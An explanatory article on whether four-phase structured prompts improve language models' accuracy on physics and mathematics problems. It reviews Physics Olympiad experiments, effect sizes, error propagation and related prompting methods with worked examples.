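# Structured problem-solving prompts for language models and their effect on accuracy in technical problems

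## What a structured problem-solving prompt asks for

A structured problem-solving prompt tells a large language model to solve a problem in named phases, usually four. The model first represents the problem by setting out what is known, what must be found and what it may assume. It then selects a strategy, executes it and checks the result. People write such prompts mainly for technical problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, where each step depends on the last and an early error can carry through to the answer. They hope the model will get more answers right by following these phases than by organising its own work.

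The phases come from teaching people and long predate language models. In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya (1945) divided problem solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying out the plan and looking back. He listed questions for students to ask in each phase, which the University of Kentucky's *Polya's Four Phases of Problem Solving* reproduces. The first phase begins with "What is the unknown? What are the data?" Planning has by far the longest list, most of it about finding a related problem that the student has already solved. The list for carrying out the plan is little more than a reminder to check each step. Looking back includes asking whether one can derive the result differently.

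Physics teachers adapted the scheme. The course materials in the University of Minnesota's *Teaching Problem Solving* have five steps: focusing on the problem, describing it in terms of physics, planning, execution and evaluation. The first two steps together cover Pólya's first phase. Students sketch the situation in everyday terms, then redraw it as a diagram with axes, symbols and the equations that connect them. Minnesota's instructors found that beginners struggle most with these two steps, so they gave them more weight in grading. In the first quarter of the algebra-based course, the two steps were worth 15 of the 25 points for a problem, and executing the plan was worth 3.

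Physics education research has mostly settled on four phases. Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, list them as representing the problem from a physics perspective, selecting a strategy, executing it and evaluating the solution. Researchers generally consider the first two the most important because the rest is largely routine mathematics. Singh (2016), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, adds a fifth phase, reflection, in which students work out what the problem has taught them. Reflection is of little use in a prompt because a model's parameters don't change while it answers, so nothing carries over to the next problem unless someone copies it into the next prompt.

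Some evidence suggests that the phases correspond to separate skills, at least in people. Meyer and Friege (2026), in *An atomized approach to assessing energy problem solving in physics*, tested 800 German secondary school students, in two rounds, on items that each covered a single phase. For example, a planning item included a correct drawing, so that students who could not draw the situation could still show that they could plan. The results fitted a model with four distinct dimensions, although evaluation was closely tied to the others, especially execution. Meyer and Friege also point out that such a test cannot measure whether students know which part of the work to do next, because the items give them that information.

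That decision is a large part of real problem solving, and researchers who work on phase models recognise that people don't go through the phases in order. Tschisgale and colleagues call the models idealised simplifications, because solvers take the phases in varying sequences and return to them. The mathematician Ian Stewart writes in a foreword to Pólya's book that in practice "all the phases get mixed up", since each discovery tends to change the plan. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) breaks the process down much further, into 29 interlinked decisions, based on interviews with experts about problems from their own work. The experts relied heavily on predictive models specific to their fields to make these decisions.

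Still, working in an orderly way seems to matter. Tschisgale, Kubsch and colleagues (2025) compared students' written approaches to physics problems and found that high performers worked more systematically, while low performers often lacked structure. This is a correlation, and good solvers may be systematic because they understand the physics, in which case imposing the system on a weak solver would do little. Stewart reports that people who coached students for the International Mathematical Olympiad came to a similar doubt. They concluded that students improve through talent and a great deal of practice, and that following Pólya's strategies does not teach them to solve problems. He adds that the strategies also disappointed early artificial intelligence programmers, but worked quite well within a richer system of machine inference.

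### One problem in four phases

Suppose someone uses a rope to pull a 20 kg sled over level ground at constant speed, and the coefficient of friction between sled and ground is 0.3. At what angle above the ground should the rope be to minimize the pulling force? This problem is well-defined, meaning it includes all the information needed and a clear goal. An ill-defined problem, such as finding the best way to get a loaded sled across a snowfield, leaves some of that for the solver to decide.

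Representation comes first. Treat the sled as a point and ignore air resistance and the weight of the rope. Four forces then act on it: its weight mg downwards, the normal force N with which the ground pushes up, friction μN backwards, and the pull F at an angle θ above the horizontal. Constant speed means that these forces balance. The easily missed detail is that the rope lifts the sled a little as well as dragging it, so the ground carries less than the full weight:

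N = mg − F sin θ

The strategy is to write down the horizontal balance, solve it for F as a function of θ, and look for the angle at which that function is smallest. Execution is then a matter of algebra and one derivative:

F cos θ = μ(mg − F sin θ)

F = μmg / (cos θ + μ sin θ)

The numerator does not depend on the angle, so F is smallest where the denominator is largest. The derivative of the denominator, −sin θ + μ cos θ, equals zero when tan θ = μ. For μ = 0.3 this gives θ ≈ 16.7°, and with g = 9.81 m/s² the force is F ≈ 56.4 N.

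A zero derivative can mark a maximum or a minimum, so the check begins with the second derivative of the denominator. This is −(cos θ + μ sin θ), which is negative for every angle from 0° to 90°, so the denominator has a maximum at 16.7° and F has a minimum. (When Tschisgale and colleagues gave models a sled problem from the German Physics Olympiad, none of the solutions included this check.) A horizontal pull would take μmg, or 58.9 N, and lifting the sled straight up would take its whole weight, 196 N. Both exceed 56.4 N, as they should. The answer also satisfies the force balance, since the horizontal part of the pull is 54.0 N, which equals 0.3 times the 180 N that the ground supports.

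If the solver had forgotten the lift and written N = mg, the force would become μmg/cos θ, which is smallest at θ = 0, and the answer would be to pull horizontally with 58.9 N. All the algebra after the first line would be correct. Comparing the answer with a horizontal pull would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong answer is the horizontal pull. The solver could find the mistake only by going back to the force diagram, and a checking phase limited to whether the number looks plausible does not require that.

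### Why written phases could change an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one of them. In symbols, the next token xₜ comes from the distribution

P(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where x₁ to xₜ₋₁ are the tokens that the model has already written in this answer. Its own output thus becomes part of its input. Once the line N = mg − F sin θ is on the page, every later token depends on it, and the correct force balance is a more likely continuation than it would be after N = mg. A prompt that asks for the forces before the answer puts such a line there early.

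Minnesota's instructors give students a similar reason for writing things down. Short-term memory holds only a few items, and extending it on paper frees students to make decisions. The parallel with a model is loose, but in both cases writing down an intermediate result keeps it available for later steps, when it might otherwise be lost.

A wrong line also stays in the input, where it can lead to more errors. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), errors accumulate as a model takes more steps. Within a single pass, the model can't erase what it has written and can only add a correction further down, so a checking phase raises accuracy only if the model finds the error and then replaces its answer.

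A prompt also adds little when it asks for steps the model would have written anyway. Tschisgale and colleagues cite a study by Kieser and Wulff in which ChatGPT-4 attempted one mechanics problem ten times and solved it five times. It generally followed the usual phases without being told to, but consistently left out the evaluation. Asking such a model to represent the problem and choose a strategy changes little, and most of the room for improvement is in the evaluation or in the quality of the work within each phase.

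### What the prompt competes with

The effect of a structured prompt depends on what the model would otherwise do. It might answer directly, with no written reasoning first. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model, by instruction or by example, to write out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning is free-form if the model chooses its order and content. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, produce long free-form reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Their developers trained them to do this, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

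Prompts also differ in whether they contain solved examples. A zero-shot prompt has none and a few-shot prompt has several. The early experiments on chain-of-thought prompting used few-shot prompts. Wei and colleagues wrote out the intermediate steps in their examples, whereas earlier prompts had shown only final answers. Van Duijn and colleagues report that accuracy on one set of school mathematics problems rose from 16% to 47%.

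Accuracy with the prompt was 31 percentage points higher than in the baseline, or comparison condition, where the model answered directly. This difference is called the gain. A structured prompt could show a large gain over direct answers simply because it makes the model write something before it answers. Testing whether the phases themselves help requires comparing the prompt with free-form reasoning.

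Four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, come up repeatedly in this research:

- GSM8K, the set in the example above, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that people wrote for the purpose, together with their solutions.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of problems from school mathematics competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong school students with 15 questions per paper, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
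- SciBench takes college-level problems from textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

### Four ways to impose a procedure

The simplest way to prompt a model to reason is with a single instruction sentence. The best-known example, "Let's think step by step", improved results on many problems when Kojima and colleagues added it to zero-shot prompts. It names no phases, so it leaves the model to reason in free form and is a natural baseline for structured prompts. A single sentence can also name phases, as in Plan-and-Solve prompting, which instructs the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

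A prompt can list every phase of the procedure. The list that Tschisgale and colleagues wrote for their Olympiad experiment uses about thirty words to have the model state its assumptions and idealisations, identify physics concepts that might be relevant, solve the problem with them and "assess the plausibility of your solution". The list sets the order of the work but not its content, so a model could follow every item on the sled problem and still write N = mg. It could also skip an item, because an instruction makes a phase more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

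A worked example shows the procedure on another problem. Tschisgale and colleagues used a small mass that slides down a track and through a vertical loop, and asked for the lowest starting height that keeps it on the track. The solution treats the mass as a point and ignores friction, identifies conservation of energy and the centripetal force as the relevant ideas, and derives a height of 2.5 times the loop's radius. It then checks that this is a length and that it exceeds the height of the loop. An example like this shows how much detail each phase needs, which a list of phases does not. But it also contains hints about the physics. If the new problem needs conservation of energy, the model may do better because of the hint, and the improvement will be wrongly attributed to the procedure.

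The last way moves the procedure from the prompt into ordinary code, which calls the model separately for each phase. Van Duijn and colleagues call such code a harness. They describe the model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which turns a prompt p into an answer a, so the code has to copy whatever the next phase needs into the next prompt. For the sled, one call might return the list of forces, a second the plan, a third the angle and the force, and a fourth a verdict on the solution.

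Separate calls give the designer more control than a single prompt. The code can ensure that the checking call happens, and can give it the problem and the final answer without the reasoning behind that answer. It can also send the work back to an earlier phase when a check fails. In self-refine, one of the methods that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the same model writes an answer, comments on it and revises it, with a different prompt for each role. But every extra call adds cost, and later phases lack any detail that the code fails to pass on.

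## A four-phase prompt tested on Physics Olympiad problems

Tschisgale and colleagues directly tested the whole four-phase procedure on six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad. They gave the problems to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, with four different prompts, two of which differed only in whether they included the phases. They also gave them to o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model, with a single prompt. Adding the phases hardly changed GPT-4o's scores, while switching to the reasoning model made a very large difference.

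Earlier work had given physics educators reason to expect a larger effect. In *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) had argued that simple prompting techniques could significantly improve ChatGPT-4's answers to conceptual physics questions. They supported this with example dialogues from May 2023 but warned that these were not a systematic assessment. Tschisgale was surprised by his result. In *AI tackling the Physics Olympiad*, an interview published by IPN, the German education research institute where he works, he says that the choice of prompt "barely made a difference", although other studies had often found it decisive.

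The six problems were all well-defined and worth 48 points in total. Because a model's solutions vary from one attempt to the next, the experimenters collected 20 solutions to each problem in each of five conditions (four for GPT-4o and one for o1-preview), or 600 solutions in total. They scored all of them with the competition's official marking schemes, which also let them compare the models with students who had attempted the same problems. Both models did better than the students on average. Tschisgale calls the comparison imperfect because the students in the later rounds had worked under exam conditions, with limited time and under stress.

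### How the four prompts build on each other

In the first condition, "no prompt", GPT-4o received only the text of the problem. The general prompt added a request for a detailed explanation. The four-phase prompt kept that request and added the thirty-word list of phases described in the previous section, from stating assumptions to checking whether the solution is plausible. The longest prompt kept all of this and added the worked example about a mass sliding through a vertical loop.

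Each prompt contains the one before it, so comparing consecutive prompts isolates the effect of the added text. Comparing the general prompt with the four-phase prompt tests whether phases help, because both ask the model to explain itself at length but only the four-phase prompt tells it how to organise the explanation.

Because the design was nested, no condition included the phases without the request for an explanation, or the worked example without the phases. The experiment therefore can't show whether the phases or the worked example would have a larger effect on their own. Since o1-preview was given only one prompt, the results also don't show how a reasoning model responds to a list of phases.

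Chat models of this generation usually write out a solution when given a physics problem, as ChatGPT-4 did for Kieser and Wulff. GPT-4o's "no prompt" baseline was therefore already free-form reasoning of some length, which is harder to beat than a bare final answer.

### The size of the differences

The experimenters report the differences as Cohen's d, a measure named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores within each group:

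d = |M₁ − M₂| / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

M₁ and M₂ are the averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. Written this way, d gives the size of a difference but not its direction. Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though these labels are only rough guides.

A value of d is easier to interpret as the chance that a random exam from the higher-scoring condition would beat a random exam from the other one. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives it for each comparison.

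| Conditions compared | What changes | Cohen's d | Chance that the higher-scoring condition wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt and general prompt | Request for a detailed explanation | 0.65 | 68% |
| General and four-phase prompt | List of phases | 0.10 | 53% |
| Four-phase prompt without and with worked example | Solved problem about the loop | 0.00 | 50% |
| GPT-4o with four-phase prompt and o1-preview | The model | 1.87 | 91% |

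The last difference favours o1-preview. Telling GPT-4o how to organise its work did not bring it close to a model trained to reason at length. But the two models differ in more than the reasoning they write, so the experiment doesn't show that free-form reasoning accounts for the whole gap.

Most of the difference among the GPT-4o conditions came from asking for an explanation. The general prompt produced almost all of the difference between the four-phase prompt and the bare problem, which was somewhere between 0.55 and 0.75. Anyone who had compared only those two conditions would probably have attributed the difference to the phases.

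Converting these values into percentage-point gains requires the standard deviation of the exam scores. If it were 4 of the 48 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, a d of 0.10 would be 0.4 points (less than one percentage point) and a d of 0.65 would be 2.6 points (about five percentage points). The gap between the models would be 7.5 points (nearly 16 percentage points).

### How much 20 solutions can reveal

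The experimenters simulated complete exams from solutions to individual problems. For each exam, they picked one of the 20 solutions to each problem at random and added up the six scores. They repeated this 100,000 times for each condition to get a smooth distribution of total scores, which they could compare with the students' distribution.

The large number can give a false impression of precision. Twenty solutions to each of six problems can be combined in 20⁶, or 64 million, ways, but all of these exams reuse the same 120 solutions. If GPT-4o happened to write several unusually good solutions to the rocket problem under one prompt, they will keep appearing in that prompt's simulated exams, and running more simulations won't reduce the effect of that luck.

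The remaining uncertainty is easy to estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of the total exam score. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of the six problem scores, and averaging 20 solutions divides each of those variances by 20. The average total therefore has a standard error of σ/√20. For the difference between two prompts with a similar spread, the standard error is

σ × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32σ

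Since d is measured in units of σ, its standard error is about 0.32, and the usual 95% margin is about 0.62 either way.

With that margin, the measured difference of 0.10 for the phases is compatible with no effect, but also with a true effect of more than half a standard deviation in either direction. The same is true of the worked example. A large benefit from the phases is therefore unlikely on these problems, but a modest one is possible. The margin for the request for an explanation runs from just above zero to about 1.3, so that difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Only the gap between the models is secure, since even the lower end of its margin is above 1.

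Settling the matter would take many more solutions. An experimenter would need to score about 390 solutions per problem under each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.2. An effect that small could still matter to someone who uses a prompt thousands of times, but finding it this way takes a lot of work.

All of these results come from repeated attempts at the same six problems from one area of physics, so they provide little evidence about how the prompts would compare on other problems.

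### Where the solutions went wrong

Each mistake in the solutions can be matched to the phase that should have prevented it. This helps explain why the phases added so little, which the scores alone don't explain.

In some solutions, the model misjudged how the objects in the problem were arranged or how they moved relative to each other, and then reasoned from the wrong picture. The four-phase prompt does little about this failure of representation. It has the model state assumptions and idealisations, but doesn't require anything like the diagrams that Minnesota's students have to draw. Newer models still have this weakness. *ScienceArena* (2026) compared fourteen recent models on science Olympiads, and the former medallists who graded the solutions commented on derivations that read fluently but rest on the wrong physical picture.

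Other mistakes arose during execution. In some solutions, the model made algebra errors. In others, it found an intermediate result but didn't use it in a later step that needed it, even though the result was still in its input. Writing a result down evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. A list of phases includes each stage once, in order, with no instruction to return to earlier results. It also offers no help with long algebra beyond telling the model to solve the problem.

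How the problem is presented may matter more here. *ScienceArena* compared asking for the solution to a whole multi-part problem at once with asking for one part at a time, keeping the earlier parts and answers in context. Asking for one part at a time generally produced better results. The model may be more likely to use an earlier result when the next question follows it directly. It may also do more work on each part, and the comparison does not separate these explanations.

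The clearest failure of checking was the missing proof of a minimum in the sled problem. The solutions without it included 40 that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to assess the plausibility of its answer (20 with the worked example and 20 without). An angle of about 17° looks plausible, so a model can follow that instruction fully without checking whether it has found a minimum. The worked example didn't help either, because its own check covers only the units and the plausibility of the result.

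A more specific instruction, such as "show that any extremum is the kind you need", might well have worked. But the prompt writer would have to know in advance that the problem involves an extremum, or else include a long list of checks for every kind of problem. Four general phases avoid this by letting the model choose the check, but in this case it used a poor one or none.

Tschisgale also notes in the IPN interview that the models consistently got particular parts of problems wrong, sometimes parts that students found fairly easy. If a mistake appears in three of 20 solutions, the model can usually do that step, and a reminder to be careful might prevent the mistake. But if it appears in nearly all of them, the model's usual method for that step is wrong, and an instruction to work through the step in an orderly way probably won't correct it.

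### Why the worked example helped on one problem

Adding the worked example did not change GPT-4o's total score (d = 0.00), but it did improve the score on one problem, about a rocket. Because the total is the sum of six problem scores, the combined score on the other five must have fallen slightly. With 20 solutions per problem, such small shifts could easily be chance.

GPT-4o improved on the rocket problem because the example supplied the physical principles the problem called for, so the model had less need to work out which physics applied. If the gain had come from demonstrating the phases, GPT-4o should have improved on the other problems too, since the phases are the same for all of them.

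The worked example gave away part of the strategy phase. This helps someone who wants a correct answer and already knows roughly what kind of problem they have. But if most of the six problems had resembled the example, the hint alone could have produced a sizeable gain. A cleaner test would compare two prompts whose worked examples have identical phases, one with the relevant physics and one with unrelated physics, and perhaps add a third prompt that only lists the principles.

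*Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) also reports that carefully chosen solved examples significantly improve accuracy in physics, even in advanced reasoning models. This seems to conflict with the d of 0.00, though less so in light of the rocket problem. Examples chosen to suit the problems tend to supply relevant physics as well as the format. Tschisgale and colleagues instead used the same loop example for all six problems, and it suited only some of them.

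### What else could have shaped the result

Under the official marking schemes, a student or model that writes down a correct formula without deriving it can lose points. Asking for a detailed explanation can therefore change the score without improving the physics. GPT-4o might solve a problem equally well under both prompts but show more of the steps that earn points under one of them. A longer answer could also lower the score by showing the marker more mistakes. For these reasons, the d of 0.65 can't be read as a difference in how often GPT-4o solved the problems.

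A different scoring rule makes the point concrete. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, represent a reference solution as a network of formulas, with arrows from each formula to those derived from it. When a solution contains one of these formulas, it also gets credit for every earlier formula on which that one depends:

S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|

Here F is the set of all formulas in the reference solution, M is the set of those formulas that appear in the solution being graded, and Anc(M) is the set of their prerequisites. The vertical bars denote the number of formulas in a set. For the sled problem, the reference solution might have four formulas: the vertical force balance, the horizontal force balance, the expression for the force F, and the result tan θ = μ. A solution that states only the expression for the force gets credit for three formulas, because both force balances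 lead to it. A solution that states only tan θ = μ gets full marks, because the other three formulas lead to it.

The Olympiad schemes withhold points for formulas without a derivation, so a prompt that only made GPT-4o explain more would raise its score. It would not raise the score under the rule used by Zhao and colleagues, which gives no extra credit for writing out steps that later formulas already imply. Withholding points is reasonable, since an unexplained formula is a worse solution for a student to hand in, but it means the Olympiad schemes measure the quality of a written solution as well as the ability to reach the answer.

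The comparison between the general and four-phase prompts is less susceptible to this problem, because both call for a detailed explanation. However, in the four phases the model also has to state its assumptions and judge plausibility, and these steps earn points only where the scheme provides for them. If the phases made the solutions easier to follow or check, the total score might not reflect it.

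GPT-4o got almost all the points on two of the six problems whatever the prompt, so no prompt could improve those scores much. These problems also add little to the spread of total scores, so they dilute d less than one might expect. Their main effect is that, in practice, only the other four problems test the phases.

As models improve, more Olympiad problems run into the same limit. *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses the seven theory problems of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad, therefore reports the share of points lost. Raising a score from 300 to 310 out of 320 adds only about three percentage points but halves the error rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. This makes small improvements near the maximum score easier to see but no more certain, because a handful of points can still depend on one lucky solution.

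Most of the problems also had public solutions, which may have been in GPT-4o's training data. If the model partly remembered a solution, it would have had less need to represent the problem and choose a strategy, so a prompt that organises those phases would have helped less. The phases might help more on problems that are new to the model. GPT-4o's repeated mistakes mean that its memory of the solutions can't have been complete, but we can't tell from the scores how much memory contributed. Polverini and Gregorcic reduced this risk by using mostly original problems, inspired by a textbook, and by avoiding a well-known physics test that was probably in the model's training data.

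Finally, GPT-4o's output changed within six weeks, although the model kept its name. Companies update the models behind their chat services, and outside experimenters usually can't hold a version fixed. Comparing prompts isolates their effect only if all the solutions come from the same version, and changes between versions could easily hide a difference as small as 0.10. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same prompts and problems would, in effect, be testing a different model.

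### Later Olympiad tests

No exact replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Several later projects gave models Olympiad physics problems, but none compared a general request for an explanation with the same request with phases added.

Some papers leave out the phases. *HiPhO* (2025), a benchmark that compares models with human medallists at physics Olympiads, asks only for a clear step-by-step solution, which is close to the general prompt. This is sensible if the phases add little, but the benchmark can't test whether that is true.

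The method in *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* works through a solution in steps, expands them and reviews them repeatedly. One of its baselines is direct prompting, in which the model writes its solution in a single pass. Any advantage over that baseline could come from the division into steps, the review or the extra computation spent on repeated passes. Testing the division into steps on its own would require a baseline with the same number of passes but no prescribed procedure.

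Models have since improved considerably. By August 2026, the strongest systems in *ScienceArena* were earning medal-level scores on several international Olympiads. They still misread diagrams and struggled to keep long physics solutions coherent, much as GPT-4o had made errors in its spatial models and forgotten intermediate results.

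## Representing the problem before solving it

Misreading a diagram is a failure of representation. A prompt can include several instructions for this phase, and each guards against a different mistake. Restating the question keeps the model focused on what it has to find. Listing knowns and unknowns records the given values and shows which ones are missing. Writing down assumptions, such as treating a sled as a point, gives the model a chance to detect a bad one. Naming the governing principle, such as conservation of energy, narrows down the equations, which begins the choice of strategy. Some methods turn the phase into a separate "understand question" tool or a checklist of variables.

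Most of these would miss the rope's lift in the sled problem, because it isn't among the given values and the model has to get it from a picture of the forces. Models up to early 2025 were weak with such pictures, according to *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026). They excelled at the algebra of quantum mechanics, but in one problem they calculated a magnetic flux correctly and then couldn't work out which way the induced current flows.

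### How a misreading spreads

In *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a problem about the Millennium Tower in San Francisco, which is slowly sinking. The building weighs 7 tons per square foot of its 20,000-square-foot base. It stands on a concrete slab 10 feet thick, which rests on 950 concrete piles, each 14 inches square and 80 feet long. Friction with the surrounding sand holds the piles up. They asked ChatGPT how much force each pile needs.

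Each pile has to support its own weight as well as its share of the building and the slab:

F = (W_building + W_slab) / 950 + W_pile

ChatGPT, running GPT-4, left out the slab and the piles. It divided the building's 280 million pounds by 950 and got about 294,700 pounds per pile. If concrete weighs 150 pounds per cubic foot, the slab adds 30 million pounds and each pile weighs about 16,300, so the answer should be about 342,600. ChatGPT's figure is 14% too low although its arithmetic is correct, and repeating the calculation would only have confirmed it. Listing the given information might have helped, because ChatGPT never used the thickness of the slab or the size of the piles.

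Reasoning models can correct an early mistake, but they often don't. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, had two small open models write 64 solutions to each of 60 AIME questions. They then made the models answer from the first stretch of reasoning alone. When this early answer was wrong, the full solution's final accuracy was 40% lower on average.

That is only a correlation, since a model that finds a question hard is likely to be wrong both early and late. Liao and colleagues therefore also planted errors by changing the result of a correct solution by 1 or 10 and having the model continue as if the altered solution were its own first attempt. A 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then answered 28.5% of questions correctly, compared with 94.8% when the result was left intact. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.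 However, the planted error was a wrong number at the end of sound reasoning, not a misreading. A misreading may be harder to notice, because everything that follows is consistent with it.

Whether an error carries through to the answer seems to depend more on the difficulty of the task than on the position of the error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 33.5% of early errors carried through, compared with 27.4% of middle errors and 22.5% of late ones. This order did not hold among errors with three or four steps remaining. In that group, 4.8% of late errors carried through on GSM8K and 38.1% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

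### Extracting the given information

One way to make a model work from a representation of the problem is to withhold the original text. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) splits the work into two calls. In the first, a model extracts the question and a numbered list of relevant facts without solving anything. In the second, a model receives only this extract and reasons from it step by step, citing the facts by number as it uses them.

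Their example is a story about Eve, who wants to eat more healthily and buys two apples and two pears. The extract has three entries:

- Fact 1: an apple costs $2.
- Fact 2: a pear costs 1.5 times as much as an apple.
- Question: what do two apples and two pears cost?

Eve and her diet are gone, and the model only has to work out that the fruit costs $10.

Struppek and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 reasoning models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini wrote the extracts in the main experiment, and each Qwen3 model wrote its own in another. The baseline was the original problem with an instruction to reason step by step. They also tested a version of Plan-and-Solve that tells the model to understand the problem and extract the variables before it plans.

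The table gives the results for the largest model. SVAMP is a set of easy word problems, and GSM-Hard is GSM8K with unusual numbers in place of the original ones. Each cell shows accuracy and the average number of tokens per question.

| Problems | Step by step | Plan-and-Solve | Extract by GPT-5 mini | Extract by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 97.0%, 1,377 | 96.0%, 1,395 | 95.7%, 429 | 95.7%, 556 |
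| GSM-Hard | 70.1%, 4,516 | 71.0%, 4,238 | 77.0%, 1,785 | 73.8%, 1,827 |
| MATH-500 | 99.0%, 4,384 | 99.0%, 4,397 | 99.0%, 2,309 | 98.0%, 2,547 |
| AIME 2024 | 90.0%, 12,343 | 90.0%, 12,358 | 83.3%, 8,964 | 86.7%, 9,395 |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7%, 15,137 | 86.7%, 14,644 | 76.7%, 11,143 | 80.0%, 11,040 |

With GPT-5 mini's extracts, the model used 47% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and 69% fewer on SVAMP. Plan-and-Solve and another prompt that told the model to list the known conditions and identify the goal changed almost nothing. These models probably do that anyway. Under both prompts, they also still had the full problem in context and could keep returning to it.

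Some of the saving came from the wording of the second prompt. When Struppek and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter model the same short instruction with either the original problem or the extract, the extract saved 25% of the tokens on MATH-500, compared with 51% under the standard prompts. Formatting the extract as a plain numbered list worked as well as the tagged format they normally used, and writing the facts as ordinary text kept most of the saving.

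The accuracy figures overstate how often each method succeeds on a single attempt, because they count a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is correct. A model with a 60% chance of solving each question on any one attempt would score 99%. A method could therefore make single answers noticeably less reliable without much change in the MATH-500 column.

The one clear gain, on GSM-Hard, came about because the model stopped correcting implausible numbers. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three and bakes 4,933,828 into muffins. She sells the rest for $2 each. Given the original text, the 14-billion-parameter model treated the number as a typo, changed it to 4.933828 and answered $16.13. Given the extract and an instruction to use only the stated facts, it gave the expected answer, −$9,867,630. Outside a benchmark, it would have been more useful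 to question the number.

Extraction can also lose information. Struppek and colleagues found rare cases where the extract left out an instruction to answer in per cent, so the model wrote 0.05 instead of 5%. On AIME questions, which are already condensed, the extracts lowered accuracy in seven of eight comparisons across the four models and raised it in none. Most of these drops amount to one or two questions on a 30-question paper. Small models were poor at writing extracts. The smallest produced the required format less than 2% of the time, and its MATH-500 score fell from 90.2% to 24.4%.

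A sensible compromise is to give the model both the extract and the original problem, and instruct it to consult the original only when something is unclear. With this approach, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 99.2% on MATH-500 and still used 41% fewer tokens than the baseline.

### Naming the principle first

*Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced Step-Back prompting, an older method that adds information to the problem instead of trimming it. It also takes two calls. In the first, the model identifies the physics or chemistry principles involved, and in the second it uses them to solve the problem. Both prompts include a solved example. One test question asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The first call should return the ideal gas law, PV = nRT. Since P = nRT/V, the pressure falls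 to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value.

They tested the method on high-school physics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, with three models of the time.

| Model | Prompt | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | Question alone | 66.4% | 70.9% |
| PaLM-2L | "Let's think step by step" | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| PaLM-2L | Step-Back | 73.2% | 81.8% |
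| GPT-4 | Question alone | 69.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4 | "Let's think step by step" | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4 | Step-Back | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| Llama2-70B | Question alone | 51.9% | 55.7% |
| Llama2-70B | "Let's think step by step" | 59.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama2-70B | Step-Back | 64.8% | 66.7% |

For GPT-4 in physics, the gain is 15.1 points over the question alone but only 1.6 over free-form reasoning, which is two or three questions on a 151-question test. PaLM-2L, a weaker model from Google, gained 8.2 points over free-form reasoning. The solved example doesn't explain PaLM-2L's gain, because the model did worse in physics when the step-by-step prompt also included one.

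Even for PaLM-2L, naming principles introduced some errors while correcting others. In physics, Zheng and colleagues report the errors corrected as 20.5% and those introduced as 11.9%, which fits 31 and 18 of the 151 questions. More than 90% of the remaining mistakes came after the model had named the principles, mostly in the reasoning and the mathematics. On GSM8K, where the principles are little more than addition and multiplication, Step-Back scored 84.3% and the step-by-step prompt scored 84.4%.

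Models of that generation were already good at this step. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT consistently began its solutions by outlining the relevant physics concepts, which students often struggle to identify. But a model that can name a principle may still fail to use it to shorten the solution. *PhySense* (2025) collects about 380 problems that physicists can solve quickly from basic principles, but for which models tend to write long, complicated derivations.

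### When the problem leaves something out

With ill-defined problems, the model has to supply part of the representation itself, whereas in the problems discussed so far it only had to organise the information it was given.

Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 40 problems from a college course in engineering physics. All had real-world settings, and 24 left out some of the necessary data. One required ChatGPT to work out how strong a wall mount must be to stop a dresser from tipping over when a child climbs it, but gave no weights or dimensions. Wang and colleagues call such problems under-specified and reserve "ill-defined" for problems with unclear goals or unclear rules about permitted steps. Here, "ill-defined" has a broader sense that includes problems with missing data.

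ChatGPT solved 10 of the 16 well-defined problems (62.5%) and 2 of the 24 ill-defined ones (8.3%). Of its 28 failures, 14 came from a wrong model of the physical situation, 8 from bad assumptions about missing data, and 6 from miscalculation. Only two of the miscalculations were on ill-defined problems, so the other 20 failures on those problems came from misrepresenting the problem.

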